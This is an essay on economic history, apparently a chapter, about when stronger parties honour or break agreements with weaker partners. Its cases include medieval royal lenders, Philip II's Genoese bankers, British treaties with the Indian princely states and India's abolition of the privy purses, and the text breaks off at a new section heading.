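The Dutch East India Company treated two partners in the spice islands of eastern Indonesia differently. In the early seventeenth century the Banda Islands were the world's only source of nutmeg. The islanders had signed agreements to sell only to the Dutch, but they kept selling to English and Asian merchants. In 1621 the Dutch conquered the islands, killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people, and used enslaved workers to tend the trees. Later in the century the company paid the ruler of Ternate yearly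 to let it destroy the clove trees in his territories, so that cloves would grow only where the Dutch controlled the harvest.

The difference probably has little to do with good faith. Banda's nutmeg trees stood on a few small islands, and the Dutch thought they could replace the people who picked the fruit. In the terms of the breach condition, the seizable value was large, because the Dutch could take what they wanted along with the land. They could seize little from Ternate, because clove trees grew on scattered islands where its ruler had authority and the Dutch had few men. The trees also grew back, so the Dutch needed his cooperation every year.

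### When the terms worsened

On Hudson Bay, the loss of a rival buyer explains when the traders' terms worsened better than their declining usefulness does. The catch at York Factory roughly halved between the early 1740s and the 1750s, yet the traders were getting better prices because the French were still competing for their furs. Higher London prices made up for part of the smaller catch, so the traders' value to the Company fell proportionally less than the catch did. Terms worsened in 1821, when the Company lost its rival, without any sudden change in the beaver population or the people who trapped them.

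A rival buyer could also be dangerous to the weaker partner. The Banda islanders' sales to other customers were one of the main reasons for the conquest of their islands. Where the stronger party could seize the source of a good, competition gave it a reason to do so before someone else did. A second buyer could raise the price of beaver because seizing a million square kilometres would not have produced the pelts. When Shah Alam turned to the Marathas, the Company did not make him a better offer, and Hastings used the move as his argument for stopping the tribute.

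No rival withdrew from Bengal in 1772, and the emperor and the nawab had lost their usefulness gradually, in different ways. Even so, the Company turned on both within about a year. The most likely reason for the timing is the Company's finances, which were so bad in 1772 that it asked the British government for a loan. A party desperate for cash values next year's gains less, which lowers δ in the breach condition and makes any agreement harder to sustain. Partners who were already easy to do without would then lose their payments first, even if they were no less useful than the year before.

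## Rulers and the lenders they could replace

Kings at war ran short of cash at least as often as the East India Company did, and their lenders had little to threaten them with because the king controlled the courts and most of the soldiers. A lender who lost his money could only refuse to lend again, so his main protection was the king's need for the next loan. But anyone else with enough money could provide that loan.

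### What refusing a loan is worth

*Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (Veitch 1986) treats loans to kings as self-enforcing agreements, like the wage contracts that Thomas and Worrall studied. Under such an agreement, a king keeps paying as long as he expects to borrow more than he pays in interest.

Barzel (1992) points out in *Confiscation by the Ruler* that a lender cannot prevent default forever by making new loans. Suppose a king owes a bank 100 at 10 per cent interest. If the bank lends him just enough each year to cover the interest, the debt passes 200 in eight years and 670 in twenty, and the king has gained nothing by not defaulting. To give him a reason to hold off, the bank must lend even more, and sooner or later it runs out of money. A king who cares only about his own gain will default when defaulting gains him the most.

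*The Theory of Sovereign Debt and Spain under Philip II* (Conklin 1996) summarises a 1989 proof by the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff that a king will never repay his lenders if they can only refuse him future credit and he can save elsewhere. In a good year he can keep the money he owes, place it with other financiers, and draw on it when a harvest or a campaign fails. This gives him the same protection against bad years as before, without the debt, so nobody should lend to him in the first place.

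People lent to kings for centuries, so either many of them misjudged the risk or something else kept kings from defaulting. Barzel suggests it was the tax a ruler can collect from his lenders.

### England's Jewish lenders

The medieval Church forbade Christians to charge interest, and by 1200 a Jewish community of a few thousand people did nearly all the lending against written bonds in England. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) describes how the Crown profited from this lending. In 1190 attackers massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of debts. Richard I's government responded in 1194 by requiring lenders to register every loan and deposit a copy in an official chest, with two Christians and two Jews holding the keys. Royal officers then helped lenders collect their debts, at interest of up to 43⅓ per cent a year. The king could also use the records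 in the chests to see how much his lenders had.

Barzel argues that this kind of tax can make a king's promise not to confiscate believable. Suppose the lenders have 100 out on loan and pay the king 20 a year. If he seizes their bonds, he gets 100 once, and the Church's ban stops him from lending it out again at interest. Seizure pays only if he can earn more than 20 per cent a year using the money himself. This is the breach condition again, with the tax as v. The promise could stop being believable if a war made cash more valuable to the king, or if untaxed competitors pushed down interest rates and therefore the tax he could collect.

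Only the tax protected the Jewish lenders. Koyama notes that a king could make believable promises to his barons because they had their own knights and castles, whereas jurists of the time held that whatever a Jew acquired belonged to the king.

In the 1230s Henry III usually demanded about £3,000 at a time from England's Jews and allowed several years for payment. In 1241 his officials took a census of Jews over the age of twelve, sealed the chests that held their loan records and set a tax of £13,333 on the community. In 1244, before it had paid in full, he demanded another £40,000. Lenders had to call in loans early or sell their bonds cheaply, often to courtiers, who collected ruthlessly and sometimes acquired the borrower's land. In 1254 Elias of London asked the king to let the Jews emigrate, but Henry refused, so they couldn't limit his demands by leaving.

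Italian merchants had been lending in England since 1223, and Barzel sees the confiscations as the predictable result of their arrival. Koyama doubts that the Italians directly replaced Jewish lenders, because they lent to a tiny elite and not to the townsmen and lesser knights who relied on Jewish credit. He attributes the confiscations more to Henry's foreign wars and to Parliament's refusal to grant new taxes after 1237. Barzel concedes that his evidence is "rather spotty" and that he couldn't test the effect of war, so Koyama's explanation seems safer for the 1240s. A generation later, little Jewish wealth was left in England. Veitch cites a rough estimate, based on a tax of 1274, that it was no more than £6,000, when Italian merchants were buying over £23,000 of English wool in a typical year.

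Henry's son, Edward I, gave up this shrunken source of income in two steps. In 1275 he agreed to end Jewish lending, and in return Parliament granted him a tax on wool exports. By 1289 he needed money again, but he had a reputation for going back on his word, and many people suspected he would revive the old system. In 1290 he expelled the Jews, which made a revival impossible, and Parliament voted him a tax worth £116,346. He also took their houses and about £20,000 in bonds, most of which he never collected.

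Koyama rejects Veitch and Barzel's view that the expulsion was a way of repudiating debt, because Edward owed the Jews nothing. A tax replaced them as a source of revenue, and the people who granted it came from the class that had borrowed from them. Concern for reputation with third parties usually discourages a breach, but the partners whose trust Edward needed in 1290 wanted this one and paid him for it. The stronger party's reputation does not protect a weaker party whose neighbours stand to gain from its ruin.

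A shortage of money seems to have had similar effects elsewhere. *From the Persecuting to the Protective State* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2013) examines 785 expulsions of Jews from European cities between 1100 and 1800 and finds that they were more likely after colder growing seasons, when incomes fell.

### Christian lenders

Barzel notes that the Italians evidently did not think they ran the same risk as the Jews, and says he doesn't know why. They may simply have misjudged the risk.

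Edward I's bankers, the Riccardi of Lucca, managed the wool tax for him from 1275 and advanced him money against it. This looked like excellent security, since the king's income passed through his lenders' hands. Koyama reports that Italian bankers charged Edward between 14 and 140 per cent a year, depending partly on the state of his finances, so they knew that lending to him was risky. By 1289 he owed the Riccardi £110,000. When war with France came in 1294, they could not raise the sum he needed. He took back the wool tax and seized their assets in England, and by the end of the decade the Frescobaldi of Florence were his chief bankers. Barons opposed to Edward II drove them out in 1311.

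Philip IV of France turned on two groups of lenders in little more than a year. On 22 July 1306 his soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in the kingdom (Johnson and Koyama 2019, *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking*). He expelled the Jews and took their property and the debts owed to them. In October 1307 he arrested the Templars, a crusading order whose house in Paris had long served French kings as a bank and treasury. Italians already had a major role in French finance by then. This fits Barzel's theory, though he thinks the French evidence is too thin to really test it. Philip kept less of the Templars' wealth than he might have hoped because the pope gave their lands to another order, the Hospitallers, though they had to pay him a large sum before taking possession. The Jews were evidently harder to do without than Philip had thought, since the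 French Crown let them return about ten years later.

The replacement lenders were no safer. In *Banishing Usury*, Dorin (2015) shows that from the mid-thirteenth century, kings, bishops and local rulers across western Europe repeatedly banished foreign moneylenders, most of them Christians from northern Italy.

Edward III borrowed from two Florentine companies, the Bardi and the Peruzzi, to pay for the opening campaigns of the Hundred Years War, which began in 1337. The companies lent against future wool revenue and received export privileges in return. Within a few years Edward had stopped paying most of what he owed them, and he turned to syndicates of English wool merchants instead. The Peruzzi failed in 1343 and the Bardi in 1346.

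Historians dispute how far Edward was to blame for the ruin of the Bardi and Peruzzi. The Florentine chronicler Giovanni Villani blamed him, and put his debts at 900,000 gold florins to the Bardi and 600,000 to the Peruzzi. Many later historians repeated these figures. In 1990 the historian Edwin Hunt argued that the companies could never have raised such sums and that the king's real debt was much smaller. Florence had also fought an expensive war over the city of Lucca, and depositors from Naples had withdrawn their money in alarm. Other Florentine banks that had lent Edward far less failed in the same years. Villani was a partner in one of those banks, which gave him a reason to blame a foreign king. Hunt is probably right about the size of the debt, but even a smaller default would have hurt companies already short of cash, so Edward probably hastened their failure without being its only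 cause.

### The Genoese and Philip II

Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, stopped paying his lenders four times (Drelichman and Voth, *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*), yet people still lent to him. A group of Genoese bankers provided most of his short-term credit. They also delivered gold coin to his army fighting Dutch rebels in Flanders, while he paid them in silver in Spain. The Bardi had not done this for Edward III on anything like the same scale.

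In September 1575 Philip suspended payments and had the loans investigated for illegal profits. The Genoese stopped lending and refused to move his money to Flanders, although each year's silver fleet would have let him pay in advance. In November 1576 his unpaid troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp, a city under Spanish control. Soon afterwards he moderated his demands on the Genoese.

The king had tried to get around the boycott. Officials sent 800,000 ducats of bullion to Spain's northern coast, but shipped less than half of it for fear of storms and the English. The Fuggers, German bankers whom the Genoese had displaced, offered to move money if he exempted them from the payment stop. They moved a million ducats in three years, whereas the army had been receiving more than two million a year.

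Conklin gives the terms of the settlement, which the two sides reached in 1577.

| Part of the settlement | Ducats |
|---|---|
| Debt that the Crown acknowledged | 15,184,464 |
| Covered by bonds that the lenders held as security and now kept | 8,132,983 |
| Remaining debt | 7,051,481 |
| Written off | 2,245,673 |
| Converted into bonds paying 3.5 per cent | about 3,200,000 |
| Paid in coin | about 1,600,000 |

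The write-off was 32 per cent of the remaining debt, or 15 per cent of the whole. The real loss was larger, because the new bonds paid 3.5 per cent and were worth less than their face value. If investors wanted 6 per cent, roughly the rate that Conklin's figures imply for the bonds held as security, the new bonds were worth 58 per cent of face value, and the Genoese lost about half of the remaining debt. But the agreement allowed them to repay their depositors in Castile with 3.5 per cent bonds at face value, so much of the loss fell on savers who took no part in the negotiations.

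A banker who lent to Philip during the boycott could have set his own terms, yet the cartel held together. Drelichman and Voth point to a "cheat-the-cheater" mechanism. The banker would have had to trust a king who was already in default, and once the king made peace with the larger group, he would have had little reason to repay the banker who had helped him. The Fuggers' experience fits this explanation, because Philip did not exempt them from the payment stop in the end.

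The Genoese also seem to have known the limits of their protection. Conklin estimates that on the eve of each bankruptcy Philip owed them between 7 and 9 million ducats in unsecured debt, and they refused to lend more. Conklin also estimates that being unable to fight in Flanders would have cost Philip over 40 million. The gap makes sense because a boycott also hurts the lenders. The king knows they will accept part-payment to end it, so they cannot safely lend him as much as the boycott would cost him.

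Historians disagree about whether the boycott made Philip settle. In the 2008 draft of their article, Drelichman and Voth used 438 loan contracts to argue against explanations based on sanctions of Conklin's kind or on foolish bankers. They think the king valued loans mainly because they evened out his income, and that the Genoese could withhold this service. Their *Serial defaults, serial profits* (2011) found that lending to him was profitable even on worst-case assumptions, because good years more than made up for the defaults. *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* (2011) showed that many contracts tied repayment to events such as the arrival of a silver fleet, which makes some defaults look like outcomes both sides had foreseen when they agreed the terms. Conklin doubts the insurance explanation, because Philip's worst disaster, the loss of the Armada in 1588, led to no default and no easier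 terms.

Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2014), in *Extorting tax grants from the Cortes*, think Philip's real opponents in 1575 were the cities of Castile, which voted taxes in an assembly called the Cortes. The Genoese borrowed from Castilian savers, so when the king stopped paying them, credit froze across the country. Trade fairs stopped, banks failed, and the cities eventually agreed to double their taxes. In later work they deny that the suspension of payments was a default on sovereign debt. The timing of Antwerp supports Conklin's account and the doubled taxes support theirs, and both pressures may well have been at work. On every account, though, Philip relied on the Genoese for something he could not quickly get from anyone else.

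This advantage depended on the routes by which silver and gold crossed Europe, and it didn't last. By 1627, according to Conklin, the Genoese could no longer keep the king's money from reaching his troops. They took unusually heavy losses in that year's bankruptcy, and bankers from Lisbon, many from families of converted Jews, replaced them as the Crown's principal lenders. Because the same lenders faced the same Crown in 1577 and 1627, this is better evidence for the effect of a substitute lender than any comparison between England and Spain.

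### How merchants made a boycott hold

Foreign merchants faced a similar danger, and there were far more of them to keep united. In 1994 the economists Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom and the political scientist Barry Weingast explained how medieval merchant guilds did this. Suppose a ruler collects tolls of 1 a year from each of a hundred foreign merchants. Ten are in his town at any one time, each with goods worth 30. If δ is 0.95, seizing everything in town is profitable unless it costs him more than 15 a year in lost tolls. He therefore robs the ten merchants if only they would stay away afterwards, since he would lose 10 a year, but not if all hundred would, since he would lose 100.

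But a boycott tends to undermine itself. When most merchants leave a town, goods become scarce and prices rise, so those who still trade there earn more. The ruler's promises to keep them safe also become more believable, because each remaining merchant is now worth a great deal to him. This draws others back. A guild with a monopoly on trade at home could prevent this by shutting out anyone who broke the boycott. Koyama stresses that without this monopoly, a guild could not have kept its members from defecting.

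In 1358 the towns of the Hanse, a league of German trading cities, broke off trade with Flanders and threatened to expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. Two years later the Flemish restored the league's privileges and added new ones. Few weak groups have had this kind of power over their own members. England's Jews lived in the towns where the king allowed them to settle, and could not leave his kingdom individually or as a group.

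### Creditors who could not boycott anyone

Lenders with modest savings can't block a king's silver shipments or close a port. Lending became safer for them once a default would also hurt the people deciding on it.

Dorn's *From credit to debt* describes English royal debt as, for centuries, little more than short-term borrowing to cover uneven spending. Lenders had good reason to keep their loans short. As late as 1672, Charles II stopped repaying London goldsmiths who had lent him more than a million pounds. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled both taxes and borrowing, and many of its members and their voters held government debt. North and Weingast argued in 1989 that this made the government's promise to repay believable. By their figures, the debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while interest on new loans fell from 14 per cent in the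 early 1690s to about 3 per cent by the 1730s.

Critics doubt that 1688 was the turning point. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and changed with the course of its wars. Gregory Clark found no break in private returns on capital around 1688, so investors in general don't seem to have felt much safer. S. R. Epstein pointed out that some other European states had borrowed cheaply long before. These objections are stronger against a sudden change than a gradual one. A parliament probably had to collect taxes and pay interest through several wars before lenders trusted it.

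Who sits in parliament also matters. Koyama cites David Stasavage's argument that even an autocrat can make believable promises if breaking them would hurt enough of his supporters. The parliament of 1290 represented people who owed money to the Jews, and it voted to expel the Jews. By the 1690s Parliament represented many of the government's creditors and voted for taxes to pay them.

Tradable bonds gave some of this protection to outsiders. *The medieval origins of the 'Financial Revolution'* (Munro, 2003) traces them to late medieval annuities, which developed in response to the Church's ban on interest. A buyer paid a town a lump sum for a yearly income and could not demand the sum back, so the arrangement did not count as a loan. If he needed cash, he had to find someone else to take over the annuity. Once bonds can be traded, a government struggles to cheat only foreigners or people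 without friends at court, because they can sell their bonds to people it doesn't want to hurt. Philip II kept paying his long-term bonds, which Castilians held, through every bankruptcy. The Genoese accepted such bonds in 1577 because they could sell them at once. His successors withheld part of the interest in the next century, so the protection was far from complete. Japan's government used bonds in the 1870s to replace the stipends of the samurai, its former warrior class.

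A few promises of this sort are still in force. In 1648 the Lekdijk Bovendams, a Dutch water board that maintained a river dike, sold a 1,000-guilder bond that paid 5 per cent interest and had no repayment date. Yale University now owns it, and in 2015 the board's successor paid twelve years' interest, €136.20. Yale has no leverage over a Dutch water board, but the board has always had local landowners who needed the dike and paid for it, and nobody there would gain much by refusing €11.35 a year. The interest was originally 50 guilders a year, more than a month's wages for a skilled craftsman, but inflation and rate cuts to 3.5 and then 2.5 per cent have reduced it to about the price of a lunch.

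## British treaties with the Indian princely states

Philip II's Genoese bankers were few enough to act together against him. Hundreds of Indian princes had agreements with Britain, but each could see how the British treated the others. If a stronger party's reputation with third parties protects weaker parties anywhere, it should have protected the princes, since breaking an agreement with one would warn the rest.

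The Indian States Committee (1929), a British inquiry better known as the Butler Committee, counted 562 states and estates under Indian rulers. They covered about two fifths of India and had a fifth of its people. Hyderabad had 12.5 million inhabitants, while some holdings in the west of the country were only a few acres. Only forty states had treaties, and the others relied on less formal grants or custom.

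### A garrison at the prince's expense

Many of the treaties were subsidiary alliances, which Richard Wellesley spread across India as the East India Company's governor-general from 1798 to 1805. A ruler who feared his neighbours accepted a permanent force of the Company's troops and paid for it every year. He promised not to negotiate with other powers or employ other Europeans without the Company's consent, and a British official called the resident came to live at his court. If the ruler fell behind with the payments, or the Company thought he might, it asked for land instead and collected the revenue itself.

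Each part of this arrangement left the ruler less able to resist the next demand. The troops took their orders from the Company, so he couldn't use them against it, and paying for them left him less to spend on an army of his own. Handing over land cleared his arrears, but he permanently lost the income from it. Rulers signed because they needed protection immediately and would lose their independence only later.

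The Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, signed a treaty with the East India Company in 1798, three years after losing a war against the Marathas. It gave him 6,000 Indian soldiers under British officers, but according to FromThePage's *The Marquess Wellesley, K.G., in India, 1798-1805*, a transcribed manuscript essay, he could use them only in wars against other states. They were no help when the Marathas stirred up revolts inside Hyderabad, and in October 1800 he had to sign a second treaty, which gave him 10,000 men he could use for any purpose. He paid for them by ceding territory he had gained by fighting on the Company's side, as Telangana360 notes in *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026).

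The nawab of Awadh, in northern India, had less choice. He agreed in 1798 to pay 7.6 million rupees a year, and Wellesley then sent more troops and billed him for them. In 1801 Wellesley's brother Henry got him to sign a treaty that gave the Company more than half his territory. The ceded land had a gross revenue of about 13.5 million rupees.

The nawab had to govern what remained of Awadh in a way that would be "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects", a clause quoted in Iyer (2010), *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*. But the Company's soldiers protected him from his subjects as well as from his neighbours, so he had little to fear if he governed badly. In 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed Awadh for misrule. The nawab, who by then styled himself king, refused to sign a treaty giving it up. There was plenty of evidence of misrule, but Dalhousie had already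 described Awadh and Hyderabad as "on the highroad to be taken under our management" in a private letter of 1848, which Iyer also quotes. William Sleeman, the resident who had reported much of the disorder, opposed annexation because he thought the Company's good name in India was worth more than a dozen Awadhs.

### The doctrine of lapse

Under Hindu law, a man without a son can adopt one, who then inherits from him. British officials had usually recognised such heirs when a prince died. In 1848 Dalhousie announced that he would treat a state left with only an adopted heir as having lapsed to the Company, unless there was a strong political reason not to. This became known as the doctrine of lapse. Iyer's data on the larger states show that it differed sharply from the practice before and after.

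| Period | Cases of a ruler dying without a natural heir | States annexed by lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1819–1847 | 26 | 1 |
| 1848–1856 | 8 | 4 |
| 1857–1884 | 16 | 0 |

Dalhousie took Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur in this way, and he wanted the other four states as well. The Company's directors in London refused to let him take Karauli, an earlier agreement allowed Orchha to adopt an heir, a nephew succeeded in Chhatarpur, and Dalhousie's successor gave back Ajaigarh. Dalhousie also annexed the small states of Jaitpur, Udaipur (not the famous Rajput kingdom) and Baghat. His successor returned Udaipur and Baghat.

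Iyer writes that the policy was extremely unpopular among the princes, yet no group of them acted to stop it. Medieval merchants who distrusted a ruler could sell their goods in another town, but by 1850 the princes had no other great power to turn to, and the Company did not allow them to conduct relations with one another. They could all see what had happened to Nagpur, but a prince who protested put his own state at risk. Concern for its reputation can restrain a stronger party only if those watching can act on what they see.

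### The pledge of 1858

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army, many of them from Awadh, mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Its leaders included the rani of Jhansi, whose adopted son Dalhousie had refused to recognise, and Nana Sahib, the adopted son of the last Maratha chief minister. The Company had declined to continue his father's pension of 800,000 rupees a year. Most princes who still had states stayed on the British side, including the Nizam, although the Company had taken the administration of his rich province of Berar from him four years earlier. So the resistance came largely from people who had already lost their position, and far less from princes who had only seen others lose theirs.

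The British government then took over India from the Company. On 1 November 1858 officials read out a proclamation in which Queen Victoria accepted the Company's treaties with the princes and promised that they would be "scrupulously maintained" (text in Milestone Documents' *Queen Victoria Proclamation about India*). She also said she wanted no more territory. Residents of Poona, once the Maratha capital, rejoiced at the assurance to the princes in an address printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal. Such loyal addresses were easy to write, so this one is weak evidence of what the residents believed.

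Lord Canning, the first viceroy, turned the promise into a rule in 1860. The British would preserve the states by recognising adopted heirs, and would intervene against serious misgovernment. In 1862 he sent rulers formal grants, called sanads, confirming the right to adopt. No state in Iyer's data lapsed afterwards, and the only district to change hands was one that the ruler of Gwalior exchanged for other land.

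Fear of another revolt explains the timing of this change much better than a wish to keep the princes' trust, which can't be the whole explanation because Dalhousie's annexations had been just as visible in 1854. Fear also explains why the British settled the question of adoption in particular, since they had seen at Jhansi what a dispossessed family could do. But it doesn't explain why the pledge lasted for ninety years, long after another revolt like that of 1857 had become unlikely.

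The princes' value as allies probably explains why the British preserved their states after 1858. Canning compared the states to breakwaters that had held back the storm of the 1857 rebellion. The British could still replace individual princes, and between 1858 and 1947 they deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states in Iyer's data, usually in favour of a son, brother or cousin. Qatar Digital Library's *Proclamation issued by order of the Viceroy and Governor General in Council* records that they took control of Baroda during an inquiry into its ruler's conduct and promised to restore an Indian administration afterwards. They deposed him in 1875, kept the promise, and gave the throne to a boy adopted from another branch of the family.

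Rulers also received better terms when the British needed them more. Under Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, fifteen rulers had to abdicate or temporarily lost their powers. By 1909 nationalist agitation was worrying the British. Lord Minto, Curzon's successor, consulted leading princes about sedition and then announced that he would rarely interfere in their internal affairs. In 1917, when the princes were supporting Britain in the First World War, the government dropped, at least for sons and other heirs in the direct line, its 1891 claim that no succession was valid until the British had recognised it.

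Mysore is the best evidence that reputation mattered too. The British had taken over its administration in 1831, leaving the maharaja a title and an allowance. When he adopted a boy in 1865, officials in India at first refused to accept him as heir, but London overruled them. In 1881 the British handed Mysore to the young man, although he had no means of forcing them to. The new terms limited what they gave up by raising the yearly subsidy from 2.45 million rupees to 3.5 million and giving the viceroy a veto over changes in the law. Still, keeping Mysore would have cast doubt on every adoption sanad in India.

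### What annexation meant for a prince's subjects

A treaty with a prince was a promise to him and his family, and his subjects had no part in it. Iyer's study is mainly about those subjects. Directly comparing annexed and princely districts would be misleading, because the British tended to annex better farmland. But a ruler's death without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856 was largely a matter of chance, and it made annexation about 67 percentage points more likely, so Iyer uses those deaths to separate the effect of British rule from that of land quality.

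In 1981 and 1991, districts where such a death had occurred had middle schools in 6.1 percentage points fewer of their villages than otherwise similar districts. Dividing 6.1 by 0.67, to allow for the deaths that didn't lead to annexation, puts the effect of annexation at 9.1 points. About 25 per cent of villages had a middle school, so this is a reduction of more than a third. By the same method, annexed districts had 46 per cent fewer villages with good roads, and infant mortality in the early 1990s was about a third higher. As a check, Iyer looked at rulers who died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, when annexation no longer followed, and found no significant effect on these services taken together.

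The results depend on eight states, four of which Dalhousie annexed. When Iyer compares only districts within the same modern Indian state, the gap in all services combined shrinks from 5.1 percentage points to 1.3. Districts where the British had deposed a ruler did no better than those they governed themselves. She takes this as a sign that good government in the colonial period had lasting effects, and suggests that the threat of deposition gave rulers a reason to govern well. The pledge of 1858 may therefore have helped the princes' subjects too, at least compared with annexation. The study can't show how those subjects would have fared if the British had never ruled India.

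### Paramountcy

The British kept their promise not to annex the states, but the rulers' rights within them shrank. Officials justified this by invoking paramountcy, Britain's position as the supreme power in India, which they refused to define. In the Hyderabad treaty of 1800, the Company declared that it had "no manner of concern" with the Nizam's relations, subjects or servants. Four years later it pressed him into accepting its choice of chief minister, and in 1820 British officers began supervising his district administration. The Indian States Committee cited these examples to show that rulers began losing rights almost as soon as the treaties were made.

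In 1877 the Government of India argued that long practice could override the treaty texts. If the party that lost by a practice had not objected, it said, the practice showed the two sides' real relationship, and "documentary claims may be set aside by overt acts". But a prince whose throne depended on the British had strong reason to keep quiet, so his silence was poor evidence that he agreed. The princes also complained that British administrators had given away rights while a ruler was a child, much as the Company had cut the stipend of the boy nawab of Bengal.

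The British could extend their powers more easily because there were several hundred states, and a concession that one weak prince made over a railway or a post office could become the rule for stronger ones. In 1919 Robert Holland, then the senior official responsible for the states, admitted that new doctrine had often grown out of precedents in individual states, that the British had not always asked for the rulers' consent, and that the process had been "to some extent arbitrary". The princes could all see how the British treated each of them, as the reputation argument requires, but officials used the same examples to extend their own powers.

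The princes had no permanent body in which to discuss any of this until 1921, when the Crown set up the Chamber of Princes, which could only advise. The Nizam stayed away. When the Butler Committee began work, several of the largest states, including Hyderabad and Mysore, declined to be represented by the lawyer the Chamber's standing committee had hired.

That lawyer, Sir Leslie Scott, and four colleagues argued that the relationship was a contract. In their view, Britain had only the powers that each state had freely ceded, which covered foreign affairs and security, and it could not acquire more by pressure. The committee agreed that the treaties were binding but rejected the rest. It held that usage had always extended British powers beyond the texts, and that nobody could list those powers in advance because circumstances changed. It concluded that "Paramountcy must remain paramount."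 It thought the relationship had been mostly harmonious, and noted that the government had intervened actively in only eighteen cases in ten years and removed three rulers from power. But it had no authority to judge the princes' grievances and had not asked the government to answer them, so its opinion that the relationship was harmonious carries little weight.

The Nizam of Hyderabad's loss of Berar shows how little a prince could do to reverse a loss. In 1853 he handed over its administration to cover the cost of another British-officered force, the Hyderabad Contingent. Canning's government returned some of the land, and in 1902 Curzon obtained a perpetual lease of Berar for 2.5 million rupees a year. In the 1920s the Nizam asked for the province back, arguing that Hyderabad was the equal of British India in its internal affairs. Lord Reading, the viceroy, replied in 1926 that no Indian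 ruler could claim to "negotiate with the British Government on an equal footing", and that the British government itself would decide any dispute it had with a state. He refused the Nizam a commission of inquiry because the 1902 agreement had closed the matter, so the renegotiated terms blocked any claim under the old ones.

### Britain leaves

The princes were satisfied with one part of the Butler Committee's report, its recommendation that Britain should not transfer them without their agreement to a government responsible to an Indian legislature. The Spectator (1929) called this recommendation very important for them.

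Britain kept to the wording of its treaties. The Indian Independence Act of 1947 ended both the treaties and paramountcy, Britain's supreme authority over the princely states. Because paramountcy was not transferred to India or Pakistan, the princes were legally free to choose their future, but the troops that had protected them for a century and a half were leaving. Britain no longer needed allies inside India, and it had much more to gain from good relations with the new governments than from a quarrel over several hundred mostly small states.

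The instrument of accession that India offered in July 1947 required a ruler to give up control only of defence, foreign affairs and communications, and did not commit him to accept any future constitution. By independence on 15 August, nearly all the rulers whose states lay within India's borders had signed, though Iyer notes that some did so under the threat of military action. Over the next two years the government persuaded or pressed them to merge their states into larger units or neighbouring provinces, and by 1950 none of them governed anything. This was forced renegotiation on a large scale, in which the rulers received pensions in place of the self-government they had been promised in all but three areas.

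The Nizam of Hyderabad, a Muslim ruling a mostly Hindu population, wanted independence, though Indian territory surrounded his state. In November 1947 he signed a standstill agreement preserving existing arrangements for a year. The two sides never reached a lasting agreement, and an armed militia loyal to him attacked villagers who opposed his rule. On 13 September 1948, with two months of the agreement left, the Indian army invaded, and he surrendered within five days. A committee that India's prime minister sent to investigate estimated that between 27,000 and 40,000 people had died during and after the invasion, most of them Muslims. The Nizam had appealed to the United Nations without result. British governments had long addressed him as their "Faithful Ally", but Britain did not intervene.

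### The privy purses

In return for their states, the rulers received tax-free yearly payments called privy purses. A common formula gave a ruler 10 per cent of his state's revenue between 100,000 and 500,000 rupees and 7.5 per cent of anything above that, up to a usual limit of 1 million. The Nizam was an exception and received about 4.3 million rupees a year. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated the mergers, told the assembly drafting India's constitution that the payments were a small price for a peaceful surrender of power, and that failing to make them would be a breach of faith. The assembly wrote a guarantee of the payments into the constitution.

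The privy purses cost about 58 million rupees a year in 1950. By 1970 the cost had fallen to about 48 million, partly because many rulers' successors received less, and inflation had reduced its value further. The government had little to gain financially from abolishing the purses, but by the late 1960s abolition had become popular in itself. Vollmer (1975), in *Die Streichung der Fürstenabfindungen*, traces the demand to the left wing of the ruling Congress party, who thought the payments inconsistent with a socialist society.

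In September 1970 a constitutional amendment to abolish the purses fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the upper house. The government then had the president withdraw recognition from all the rulers by executive order. The Supreme Court struck the order down in December, so the constitutional guarantee protected the princes for a time. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a large majority in the general election of March 1971, and that December Parliament passed *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, which abolished the purses and extinguished "all rights, liabilities and obligations" attached to them. A 1972 bill removed most of the remaining privileges, and the law minister told the upper house that the bill's transitional provisions would help the former rulers "adjust progressively to the changed circumstances" (Rajya Sabha, *The Rulers of Indian State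 (Abolition of Privileges) Bill, 1972* (1972)).

In 1948 India had strong reasons to treat each ruler generously, because others who had not yet signed were watching. By 1970 it had no more princely states to win over, so concern for its reputation gave the princes less protection. Most of those who signed still received their payments for more than twenty years, much longer than the Mughal emperor had been paid for Bengal.

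Two groups of petitioners later asked the courts to restore what the amendment had abolished, but the Supreme Court of India rejected their claims in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993).

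## Small states, rival powers and outside guarantees

When the Indian army entered Hyderabad in 1948, the Nizam needed a third power to take his side, and none did. Other states too weak to defend themselves fared better. Some lay between rivals that both preferred an independent neighbour to a stronger enemy, and some had written promises of protection from larger states. Since 1945 nearly all of them have also benefited from a general rule against taking territory by force.

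### How states disappear

Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By that definition, an Indian state died when its prince signed a subsidiary alliance, however much land he kept. From 1816 to 1945 a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

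Fazal's book *State Death* (2007) starts from the fact that nearly half the states on the map of 1816 no longer exist. Some merged or broke up rather than being ended by force. According to unverified study notes on Knowt, a revision site, her earlier article counted 50 state deaths between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violent. According to the same notes, she included only states with at least 500,000 people and either diplomatic recognition or membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations. This rule leaves out most small or unrecognised societies, so the record probably makes powerful states' treatment of weaker societies look better than it was.

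Commercial treaties gave little protection. Fazal found that African and Asian countries with trade agreements with France or Britain were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted French or British embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it annexed all three.

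### Between two rivals

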